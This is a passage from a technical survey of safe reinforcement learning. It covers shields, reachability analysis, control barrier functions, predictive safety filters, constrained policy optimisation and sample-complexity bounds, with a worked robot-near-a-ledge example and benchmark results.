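The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. From 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100, which the specification forbids. When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since closing it at 3 could empty the tank before the valve is allowed to open again. Both thresholds come from planning ahead, so the designer did not have to write them into the specification.

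The abstraction must allow everything the real system can do, but it can leave out details that don't affect safety, such as how much energy the tank's heater uses at each water level. The agent learns those details itself. The computation needed to build a shield therefore depends on the specification and the abstraction, however complicated the rest of the system is.

If the real system does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won and the shield's guarantee no longer holds. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the specification requires the pump to be both on and off, and the shield's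 behaviour is undefined. The paper's method monitors the assumptions while the system runs and rewrites the specification after a violation. It revises the assumptions first, and if no shield can meet the original requirements under the new assumptions, it weakens the requirements too. In the mine, that would reduce protection against either flooding or explosion.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. The shields with reported computation times each took at most about two seconds to compute. The shielded agents never violated their specifications, and in most tests they learned faster than unshielded ones. Both grid-world shields used an exact abstraction, so those two tests didn't show how a rough abstraction would perform.

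### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability: the same game in continuous space

A car or an aircraft moves through a continuum of states, which no designer can list. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which grew out of the theory of differential games, handles this by attaching a number to each state. The designer chooses a safety margin $g(s)$ that is negative in failure states, such as the distance to the ledge. The safety value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the agent will ever have from then on, if it acts as well as possible while disturbances do their worst. In discrete time it satisfies

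$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\; \max_a \min_w V\big(f(s,a,w)\big) \Big\},$$

where $f$ gives the next state and $w$ ranges over all disturbances within a stated bound. The states with $V(s) \ge 0$ make up $\Omega^*$.

For the robot approaching the ledge, $V = x - v^2/2$, which is how far from the edge it would stop under full braking. At 2 metres from the edge and 1 metre per second, $V$ is 1.5 metres. The filter leaves the agent's actions unchanged while $V$ is well above zero and brakes fully when $V$ falls to zero. If a slope might reduce the robot's maximum deceleration from 1 to 0.8 metres per second squared, $V$ becomes $x - v^2/1.6$, and the robot has to start braking earlier.

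The designer needs the equations of motion and a bound on the disturbances, but not their probabilities. The analysis produces a safe set and a controller that keeps the system in it. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) gives the example of an aircraft that will always hold its proper altitude, heading and velocity in uncertain wind.

The main drawback is the amount of computing. The standard method stores $V$ on a grid, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, according to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017). With 100 grid points per variable, the robot's distance and speed need 10,000 values, and six variables need a trillion. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit of exact dynamic programming at about six continuous dimensions, too few for most walking robots. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability*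 avoids storing the table by using the structure of systems in which commands enter the equations linearly, and other researchers train neural networks to approximate $V$. An approximate value can be wrong near the boundary of the safe set, where the filter relies on it.

### Barrier functions: a speed limit that tightens

A designer who can guess a good safe set doesn't have to solve the game. A control barrier function is a function $h$ that is non-negative exactly on the proposed set, together with a proof that from every state in the set some available command satisfies

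$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, h$$

for a chosen constant $\alpha > 0$. The condition allows $h$ to fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) is the standard overview.

If the dynamics have the form $\dot{x} = f(x) + G(x)u$, where $u$ is the command, the barrier condition is linear in $u$. At each moment the filter solves for the command that meets this condition and is closest to the agent's own. This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve very quickly, so the method works for systems far too large for a grid.

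Suppose a robot obeys speed commands exactly, and let $h$ be its distance $x$ from the ledge in metres. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it may approach at up to $0.5x$ metres per second. At 2 metres the limit is 1 metre per second, and at 20 centimetres it is 10 centimetres per second. A robot that always drives at the limit halves its distance from the ledge every 1.4 seconds and never reaches it.

Now suppose that the floor slopes, and the robot drifts towards the ledge at 0.3 metres per second on top of its commanded speed. If it drives at the limit, its distance after $t$ seconds is

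$$x(t) = (x_0 + 0.6)\,e^{-0.5t} - 0.6.$$

Starting from 2 metres, the robot goes over the edge after about 2.9 seconds, even though the filter enforces its limit the whole time. Limiting the commanded speed to $0.5x - 0.3$ restores safety, because the robot's true speed is then at most $0.5x$ again. Closer than 60 centimetres, the new limit is negative and the robot has to back away. A robot that can't reverse would have no safe set on this floor, since the drift would eventually carry it over the edge from any distance.

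The original filter still guarantees that a robot obeying it never gets more than 0.6 metres past the ledge. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) develops this weaker kind of guarantee, in which a disturbance enlarges the set that the system is certain to stay in. An overshoot of 0.6 metres may be acceptable at a painted line, but not at a ledge. The designer can still use the result by applying the original rule to an imaginary line 0.6 metres before the ledge. The speed limit is then $0.5(x - 0.6)$, which equals the corrected limit of $0.5x - 0.3$.

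The correction works only if 0.3 is the largest possible drift. With a drift of 0.4, the corrected robot still falls after about 4.8 seconds. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) lists slow or saturated actuators, delays, rounding and noise among the causes of mismatch, and describes finding a bound on the disturbance as an important design step. Errors in measuring the state add to the problem. If the robot moves at 1 metre per second, a position reading that is 0.2 seconds old is off by 20 centimetres.

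*Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (2025) claims safety under any bounded disturbance, even if the designer doesn't know the bound. The method adds a term that grows without limit near the edge of the safe set. For the robot, the speed limit might become $0.5x - 0.1/x$. With a drift of 0.3 metres per second, the robot then stops about 24 centimetres from the ledge. With a drift of 3 metres per second, it would stop 3 centimetres away, but only if its motor could cancel the drift by driving backwards at 3 metres per second. Since every motor has a top speed, the designer still needs to know that the disturbance will never exceed what the motor can counteract.

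Finding a valid $h$ can also be hard. If the robot's commands set its acceleration instead of its speed, distance alone no longer works as a barrier, because the command has no immediate effect on how fast the distance shrinks. The function $x - v^2/2$ works, but it is the reachability value described earlier. For a complicated machine, the designer may have no such formula.

### Predictive filters: always keep a way out

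A predictive safety filter needs only a small safe set in advance, such as standing still on firm ground, and checks at every step that the machine can still reach it. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes the procedure. The filter receives the agent's proposed action and searches for an $N$-step plan that begins as close to that action as possible, breaks no constraint, and ends in the safe set. If the search succeeds, the machine carries out the first step of the plan. If it fails, the machine follows the rest of the last successful plan and, once it reaches the safe set, uses a controller that keeps it there.

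Suppose the robot is 3.5 metres from the ledge, moving at 2 metres per second, and the agent proposes to hold that speed for half a second. This would bring the robot to 2.5 metres from the ledge, and it needs 2 metres to stop, so the filter allows the action and stores the braking plan. If the agent proposes the same action again, the robot would end up 1.5 metres from the ledge, too close to stop. The filter makes it slow down instead, and the stored plan guarantees that it can stop in time. Safety at each step follows from the plan made at the step before, so the robot must start in a state from which a safe plan exists.

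In the simplest version, the dynamics must be known exactly wherever the plans go, though Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for unknown regions by keeping plans out of them. Their full version works with an uncertain model by surrounding each plan with a margin that grows with the number of steps, and it guarantees safety only with a chosen probability. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, later point out that minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem that always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works, although the system may break some constraints on the way.

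Fixing the backup policy in advance takes less computation. The filter simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy, such as full braking, and accepts the action if the simulated robot stops in time. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three methods of this type and compares the sets of states in which each one leaves the agent's actions unchanged. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) notes that the standard form of one of these methods guarantees safety only if the dynamics are known perfectly. The paper's version tolerates disturbances up to a stated bound, if the backup policy can keep the system inside the small safe set under all such disturbances.

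### Learning behind a perfect filter

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not reduce the agent's performance in the long run. Engineers have often assumed that filters make agents perform worse, and the paper cites reports of agents that repeatedly attempt unsafe actions, triggering overrides that make the machine oscillate.

The main idea is to treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes an action $a$, the filter turns it into $\phi(s,a)$, and the agent sees only the reward and next state that follow. From the agent's side this is an ordinary MDP, which Oh and colleagues call the filtered MDP. They prove three things about it:

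- However the agent learns, and whatever it tries, it never leaves $\Omega^*$.
- A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
- If a policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best return in the filtered MDP, then running it through the same filter gives a return within $\epsilon$ of the best policy that never risks failure.

The proof of the last claim is short. As $a$ ranges over all actions, $\phi(s,a)$ ranges over exactly the safe ones, since the filter produces only safe actions and leaves each of them unchanged. Therefore

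$$\max_{a \in A} \Big[ r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V(s') \Big] = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V(s') \Big],$$

where the next state $s'$ follows the action that the machine actually carries out. The left side is the equation for the best value behind the filter, and the right side is the equation for the best value under categorical safety. Each equation has only one solution, so the two best values are equal.

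The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- $\Omega^*$ is not empty and contains its own boundary, and every training run starts inside it.
- The transition probabilities and rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists, and it doesn't change over time either. (There are also some technical conditions on measurability.)
- The learning algorithm's own requirements, such as suitable step sizes and enough exploration, still hold behind the filter.

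Alshiekh and colleagues had already argued that learning converges behind a shield because the shield and the MDP together form another MDP. They had also proved that their shield interferes as little as possible given the abstraction. Oh and colleagues add a comparison with the best safe policy in the real MDP, for which they need $\Omega^*$ itself.

This requirement is demanding. Suppose the delivery robot has a third route, half a metre from the ledge, with a reward of 8 and no risk of a fall. An agent behind a perfect filter ends up taking that route. A cautious filter that blocks everything within a metre of the ledge is just as safe, but its agent will never earn more than 6, however long it trains. The theorem also compares the agent only with other agents that never risk a fall, so matching the best of them still leaves the short route's reward of 10 out of reach.

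An agent trained behind a filter comes to depend on it. When the robot proposes to drive off the ledge, the filter steers it away, so nothing bad happens and the robot has no reason to stop proposing it. The guarantee holds only while the filter is running. A designer can penalise the agent for each override, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does to make its robot rely less on the recovery policy. But penalties change what the agent optimises. In one of the grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent that could submit a ranked list of three actions found the shortest path only when there was no penalty for overrides. Alshiekh and colleagues say that the shield has to stay on after training even when overrides are penalised.

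### Zero violations, with a simulator

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe learning methods. In "Goal", a small car drives to a target inside a square wall without hitting any of four pillars. In "Circle", it follows the edge of a circle as fast as it can without crossing a wall. The car's observations have 72 dimensions in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for a grid, so the filters had to be approximate.

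They used reinforcement learning to train a safety value function and a fallback policy that tries to keep the car safe, and built two filters from these. The value-based filter overrides the agent if the learned value is too low. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the simulated car comes safely to a near stop. For comparison, they trained one agent with constrained policy optimisation and another with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. The soft actor-critic agent had no constraints except that a violation ended the run.

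Each method had five runs with different random seeds, of 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

| | Violations in training | Return in Goal | Return in Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout filter | None | Level with the value-based filter | Highest, and reached soonest |
| Value-based filter | Some, but fewer than both unfiltered methods | Level with the rollout filter | Level with soft actor-critic |
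| Soft actor-critic, no filter | Most in Circle, second most in Goal | No higher than with the filters | Level with the value-based filter |
| Constrained policy optimisation | Most in Goal, second most in Circle | Much lower, but caught up with further training | Very low, and below the rollout filter even with further training |

The rollout filter may have helped most in Circle because driving fast near the wall brings both high rewards and crashes. Oh and colleagues suggest that removing the crashes left the agent with more useful experience. In Goal, the car can often drive straight to the target without going near anything dangerous, so there was less for the filter to remove.

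The results agree with the theorem, although neither filter is known to be perfect in the theorem's sense. The comparison with constrained policy optimisation is weaker than it looks. The main text describes the methods as having the same model capacity, but constrained policy optimisation used hidden layers of 64 units and the others used 256, according to the appendix of the extended version. Oh and colleagues also chose the threshold of the value-based filter by trying a range of values and keeping the one with the highest return and fewest violations, which a robot that had to learn safely the first time could not do.

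Oh and colleagues describe their approach as model-free, which is accurate for the agent. The fallback policy and value function also come from a model-free algorithm, trained with a simulator. But the rollout filter predicts the next hundred steps before each action, which requires a program that can simulate the car from its current state. In this experiment the program was presumably the benchmark's own simulator, so its predictions would have matched what the car then did. For a real car, engineers can only build a program that approximates its behavior.

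The value-based filter needs no simulation after training, but unlike the rollout filter, it let violations through. Oh and colleagues attribute these violations to errors in the neural network. They call the rollout filter provably valid for these tasks because a stationary car is known to be safe, but the proof holds only if the simulated car stops where the real one would.

The zero also excludes any failures while the filter was being trained. According to the appendix, this training took two million steps, twenty times as long as a run of the Goal task. A training run ended whenever the car hit something or came within 2 centimetres of doing so. Oh and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but a network can hardly learn which states lead to a crash without examples of them, and an untrained fallback policy has no way to avoid them. On a real robot, these failures would be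 the accidents that the filter is supposed to prevent. Oh and colleagues point out that one filter can serve any number of tasks, as long as the dynamics and the failure states stay the same, so the failures need to happen only while that filter is being trained.

Real machines with approximate models have come close to zero failures but have not eliminated them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in the real world. A recovery policy took over when the robot was about to fall, and they used a simplified model of its dynamics to decide when to hand control back. The robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes.

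### The price of caution

Most practical filters are more restrictive than a perfect one. Two metres from the ledge, the barrier rule limits the robot to 1 metre per second, although the robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared and so could stop in time from 2 metres per second. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 would allow that speed, but staying within the limit would then require braking twice as hard as the robot can. A fixed backup policy is restrictive too. If the policy can only brake, the filter will reject a manoeuvre that is safe only because the robot could swerve.

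*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) notes that many earlier demonstrations involved small or nearly linear systems that stayed well away from their limits. A racing car has to operate close to its limits to be useful, and its designer has to trade performance against caution for that task. Neural networks have since extended filters to walking robots and high-speed racing, but, as the value-based filter showed, a learned approximation loses the formal guarantee unless something else, such as an accurate simulation, checks its decisions.

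It is even harder to keep a car both safe and useful around people. If a pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, a car that must never hit anyone may have to crawl or stop. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes research that makes filters less conservative by adjusting their assumptions as the robot becomes more or less certain about what a person will do. This makes the robot more useful, but the safety guarantee then depends on how well the robot predicts people.

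A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions under which it should never fail, and categorical safety always means safety within such a domain. The mathematics doesn't show how likely real conditions are to stay inside it. Widening the domain protects the machine against more conditions but shrinks the safe set, sometimes to nothing. If the robot on the sloping floor can reverse at no more than 0.5 metres per second and the domain includes a constant drift of 0.6 metres per second, the safe set is empty, and no filter can keep the robot from falling under that drift.

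## What does constrained optimisation still promise without a model?

Without a dynamics model, a designer can still write down a constrained MDP with the same reward, cost and budget as before. Linear programming no longer works, because its flow equations contain the transition probabilities. Nobody can build a perfect safety filter either without knowing which transitions are possible. A model-free agent has to run a policy to learn how dangerous it is, adding up the costs it incurs and using the average as an estimate of $C(\pi)$.

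### Learning the policy and the price together

The agent can improve its policy without knowing the dynamics because the transition probabilities cancel out of the calculation. The policy is usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$. The probability of a whole run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum in which only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$. The gradient of the expected return is therefore

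$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the return of the run. The agent can estimate the right side from sampled runs. Replacing $R$ with the run's total cost gives the gradient of the expected cost.

Primal-dual methods use both gradients. In each round the agent collects some runs, shifts $\theta$ slightly in the direction that raises $J - \lambda C$, and then raises or lowers the multiplier $\lambda$ in proportion to how far the estimated $C$ is above or below the budget, never letting $\lambda$ fall below zero. This search is usually expected to end at a good policy because there is no duality gap, but that guarantees little about the policies along the way. The convergence proofs also require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. As Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive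 Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, the agent may therefore run many policies that exceed the budget before the multiplier has risen enough to correct them.

The price can also overshoot. Let $p$ be the probability that the delivery robot takes the short route, so that its return is $6 + 4p$ and its expected cost is $0.1p$, with a budget of 0.05. If the policy and the multiplier both change gradually, they follow

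$$\dot p = 4 - 0.1\lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = \alpha\,(0.1p - 0.05),$$

and combining the two equations gives

$$\ddot p = -0.01\,\alpha\,(p - 0.5).$$

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. If a robot starts at $p = 0.3$ with the correct multiplier of 40, $p$ swings between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, and the fall rate swings between 0.03 and 0.07. The fall rate averages exactly the budget over time, but it is over budget half the time.

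A delay causes the swings. The multiplier keeps rising while the robot's cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit, and then pushes the cost well below it. Stooke and colleagues recognised the usual multiplier update as an integral controller, which is a controller that responds only to accumulated error. Curvature in the reward and cost functions can damp the oscillation, but the robot's reward and cost are both linear in $p$, so it gets no damping.

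Their remedy is PID control, a standard engineering technique that adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current overspend, $I$ is the running total of overspend, and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. For the delivery robot, the proportional term adds friction of $-0.01 K_P\,\dot p$ to the spring equation, so the swings die out. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. The integral term is still necessary because the robot needs a multiplier of 40 even when its overspend is zero, and only the running total can provide that.

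Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, OpenAI's 2019 set of simulated tasks. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged machine with twelve joints. They earn reward for reaching goals and incur costs for touching hazards, which don't necessarily slow them down. With the usual update, the cost oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. Raising the multiplier's step size removed the oscillation, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding a proportional term damped most of the oscillation while keeping the reward high. It also reduced the total cost above the limit during training, over a wide range of step sizes, in all four environments where they measured this.

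### Constrained policy optimisation and its worst case

Constrained policy optimisation, the method of Achiam and colleagues, tries to keep every policy close to the budget during training. It recalculates the multipliers from scratch at each update, so they can't accumulate an overshoot, and it changes the policy only a little at a time. A trust region limits each change by capping the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the old and new policies, averaged over the states the agent visits. With a limit of 0.01, the delivery robot can change its probability of taking the short route by at most 7 percentage points per update.

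The steps have to be small because the agent's data come from its old policy. The cost advantage of an action is the extra cost the agent expects if it takes that action once and then returns to its current policy. The change in expected cost between the old policy and the new one depends on the cost advantages of the new policy's actions in the states the new policy will visit. The agent has no data from those visits, so it uses the states the old policy visited. This approximation gets worse as the two policies differ more.

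Achiam and colleagues bound the error. If $\kappa$ is the size of the trust region and $M$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state, then

$$C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\;\gamma\, M}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $M = 1$, the second term is about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound allows a violation fourteen times the largest possible cost. The bound is still uninformative with a discount factor of 0.9, where the second term is 12.7 and the largest possible cost is 10. The effective horizon is squared for much the same reason as in the simulation lemma. Changing the policy at one step alters the states, and so the costs, at all later steps.

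The designer would have to make the trust region about 78,000 times smaller to reduce the slack to 5 with a discount factor of 0.99. The delivery robot would then need roughly 3,000 updates to go from almost always taking the long route to taking each route half the time. The value $M = 1$ is only an example. $M$ is smaller if the new policy resembles the old one in every state, but the trust region limits only the average difference, so the policy can still change a lot in a state it rarely visits. With costs of up to 1 per step, $M$ could be as high as 100.

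The paper also shows that an update would never exceed the budget if it penalised distance from the old policy heavily enough and the first policy was within budget. However, for discount factors close to 1, this stronger guarantee needs a penalty so steep that the policy would hardly change, so Achiam and colleagues replaced the penalty with the trust region. In practice, the algorithm approximates the trust-region version, using linear estimates of reward and cost from sampled runs. When an update leaves the policy so far over budget that no step within the trust region can fix it, the algorithm ignores the reward and takes a recovery step to lower the cost.

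Sampling adds an error that the bound leaves out. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends the analysis, acknowledges this omission in its own bounds and in the original ones. Suppose the delivery robot always takes the short route, falls twice as often as its budget allows, and estimates its fall rate from batches of 100 deliveries. About 6 per cent of the batches will contain five falls or fewer, so the policy will look acceptable in those batches.

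In experiments, constrained policy optimisation did much better than its worst case. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated point, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, and trained the first two to collect apples while avoiding bombs. Constrained policy optimisation held the cost near the limit in every task, while a primal-dual method often over- or under-corrected. In one primal-dual run, the four-legged robot kept its cost roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th iteration, and the cost then rose faster than the multiplier. Fixed penalties did worse than the primal-dual method. With a penalty of 1, the same robot accumulated massive costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

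In most tasks in these experiments, the designers tightened the constraint by adding to each step's cost the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. That prediction came from a model the agent learned during training, so the method was not purely model-free in those tasks. Its advantage over primal-dual methods also didn't carry over to harder tasks. According to Stooke and colleagues, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as this one or better in the comparison that accompanied Safety Gym two years later.

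### What a clean record proves

Without a model, the evidence that a policy is safe comes from trials. Suppose an operator wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that the robot falls on at most 5 per cent of its crossings beside the ledge. If the true rate were above 5 per cent, the probability of $n$ crossings in a row without a fall would be less than $0.95^n$. This bound first drops below 0.05 at $n = 59$, so the operator needs 59 crossings without a fall.

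The short route has a true fall rate of 10 per cent, so the probability of 59 clean crossings is $0.9^{59}$, or about 0.002. The test will almost certainly reject the route, as it should, but the robot will usually have to fall first. The test also rejects most policies that do meet the limit. A robot with a true fall rate of 4 per cent would pass only 9 per cent of the time. Allowing one fall makes such a robot more likely to pass but raises the number of crossings to 93.

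Stricter limits need longer records: at 95 per cent confidence, showing a rate of at most 1 per cent takes 299 clean crossings, and showing a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. No number of crossings can show a rate of zero. These figures also apply only to a fixed policy, whereas a learning agent changes its policy after every update. Showing a rate of at most 5 per cent takes 59 clean crossings for one policy, so doing it for each of 500 successive policies would take 29,500.

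### How much experience a budget requires

The corresponding question for a whole MDP is how many samples an agent needs before it can output a policy that is nearly optimal and within budget. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, answer it for an agent that can query a simulator from any state. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may exceed the budget and fall short of the best return, each by up to $\epsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may fall short on return but must stay within the budget. Both guarantees hold with a chosen probability, and the budget applies to expected cost, so "zero violation" here still allows falls.

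With $S$ states and $A$ actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are

$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}, \qquad \text{strict: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

The relaxed case needs as many samples as an MDP with no constraint. The strict case needs more by a factor of $1/\big((1-\gamma)\zeta\big)^2$, where the Slater constant $\zeta$ is the gap between the budget and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the extra samples in general.

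The factor is easier to read if we measure the gap as a share of the highest possible cost, $1/(1-\gamma)$. A gap of 10 per cent multiplies the number of samples by 100, and one of 1 per cent multiplies it by 10,000. For 100 states, 10 actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and an allowed error of 1, the relaxed formula gives about a billion samples. With a gap of 10 per cent, the strict formula gives a hundred billion.

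The extra samples are needed for a safety margin. To be sure of meeting the real budget, the agent plans with a slightly smaller one, and each unit of budget it gives up reduces its reward by the Lagrange multiplier, which can be as high as $1/\big((1-\gamma)\zeta\big)$. If the agent may lose only $\epsilon$ of reward, the margin can therefore be no wider than about $\epsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, and its cost estimates must be at least that accurate. Since the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, this accuracy requirement accounts for the whole difference between the two formulas.

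The delivery robot's multiplier is 40, so planning with a budget of 0.04 instead of 0.05 loses 0.4 of reward per delivery. The resulting policy meets the real budget if the robot estimates the fall probability, which is really 0.1, to be at least 0.08. It takes about 600 crossings, including about 60 falls, to make an estimate that high 95 per cent likely. An operator who will accept a loss of only 0.2 must halve the margin, and so needs about 2,400 crossings and 240 falls.

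With a budget of zero the gap is zero too, and the strict formula has no finite value.

The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues is model-based. It samples every state-action pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities, and runs a primal-dual method on the estimated MDP. Its guarantee holds even if the policies oscillate, because it outputs a mixture that picks one of the intermediate policies at random before each run. The best model-free method they cite for the relaxed problem needs samples in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)^5$. At a discount factor of 0.99, that is 10,000 times more than their algorithm needs.

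More recent work extends the results beyond simulators of this kind. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) considers an agent that must run whole episodes of $H$ steps. It obtains $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ for relaxed feasibility and $SAH^5/(\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for strict, so learning without a simulator need not take more samples. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same dependence on $\epsilon^2\zeta^2$ when the goal and the limit are averages per step. All these figures count samples, but an agent learning online in the real world causes real accidents while collecting them.

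### Staying within budget from the first trial

An agent that doesn't know which actions are dangerous can't guarantee that even its first policy is safe. Suppose a robot faces two unfamiliar routes and knows only that one always ends in a fall. Whatever policy it starts with, it takes one of the routes at least half the time. That route could be the dangerous one, so no first policy can guarantee a fall rate below 0.5.

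An agent can learn within a budget if its designer already knows a safe policy. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot knows that the long route never causes a fall but knows nothing about the short one. The short route might cause a fall every time, so with a budget of 0.05 the robot may try it on one delivery in twenty. After 100 crossings with ten falls, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the fall probability is about 0.17, and the robot may take the short route on three deliveries in ten. A bound that has to hold throughout learning would need to be somewhat higher. With more data, the share of deliveries by the short route approaches one half, which is the best policy for this budget.

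DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration), an algorithm that Archana Bura and colleagues published in 2022, applies this principle to finite constrained MDPs. The designer supplies a safe baseline policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget. DOPE adds a bonus for uncertainty to its reward estimates, which favours unfamiliar actions, and a margin for uncertainty to its cost estimates, which restricts it to policies that stay within the budget even on pessimistic assumptions. It follows the baseline until another policy meets that restriction. With high probability, no policy it runs exceeds the budget. DOPE is a model-based method because it estimates the transition probabilities as it goes.

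The gap between the baseline's cost and the budget lets the robot explore. The robot may still fall on up to 5 per cent of its deliveries while it learns. If the budget were zero, there would be no gap, and the robot could try only actions it already knew were safe.

Methods that search directly over neural-network policies face the same problem. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, note that an earlier interior-point method, which penalises the policy for approaching the limit, needs a safe policy to start from. Their method calculates how many episodes the agent must collect before each update so that a safe policy leads to another safe one with a chosen probability. It can also recover from a slightly unsafe policy. The chosen probability applies to a single update, so a designer who wants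 95 per cent confidence that all 500 updates in a run are safe should allow a risk of only 1 in 10,000 at each.

Avoiding unsafe states altogether during training requires a stronger assumption. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) assumes that the data are collected by a behaviour policy whose runs stay inside a safe set. This policy can come from a hand-written controller or from recordings that contain no unsafe states, and it must be random enough to explore. The agent then learns a better policy that stays close to it. Lim and colleagues describe the assumption as mainly conceptual and acknowledge that in practice their formulation allows a small probability of visiting unsafe states. A policy fitted to safe recordings may still do something that isn't in them.

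In *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues aim only for the final policy to be safe. They say that preventing all violations during training relies on a known dynamics model or a carefully designed energy function, which scores how close each state is to danger.

### Benchmarks with a budget of zero

For several years, researchers mostly compared model-free methods on how well they kept to a positive budget. Safety-Gymnasium, which Jiaming Ji and colleagues released in 2023, maintains and extends the Safety Gym tasks. A typical budget in it is 25 per episode. If each unsafe step counts as 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a robot can touch hazards for 2.5 per cent of the episode and stay within the budget.

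A budget of zero was much harder to meet. Zhang and colleagues compared five methods on six tasks, from robot control to driving, and found that methods which include safety only in the training objective barely reach zero-cost policies even at convergence. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) ran a larger test, comparing ten existing methods and one of their own on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They set every existing method's budget to zero and trained each for 20 million steps, with five random seeds. They recorded the share of episodes without any violation and the "safe reward", the average return when an episode with a violation counts as zero.

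The table gives both numbers for four of the methods. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that limit how far a policy moves in one update, and their Lagrangian versions add a multiplier.

| Task | SB-TRPO | Constrained policy optimisation | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 81%, 11 | 86%, 7.5 |
| Point Push | 79%, 0.33 | 77%, −1.2 | 78%, −0.49 | 59%, −0.29 |
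| Car Push | 71%, 0.38 | 93%, −1.3 | 89%, −0.19 | 65%, −0.13 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 79%, 0.09 | 47%, 1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 1.4 | 82%, −0.73 | 75%, 0.23 | 45%, 1.2 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 60%, 72 | 58%, 510 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98%, 48 | 99%, −3.8 | 33%, 1.3 | 57%, 18 |

On the four Push and Goal tasks, where the robots have to get past many hazards, no method came close to zero violations. Constrained policy optimisation was the safest of these four methods on three of the tasks, but its reward was negative on all four tasks, and a robot that stood still would probably have done better. SB-TRPO was the only one with a positive safe reward on every task, but it had violations in 21 to 34 per cent of episodes on the harder tasks.

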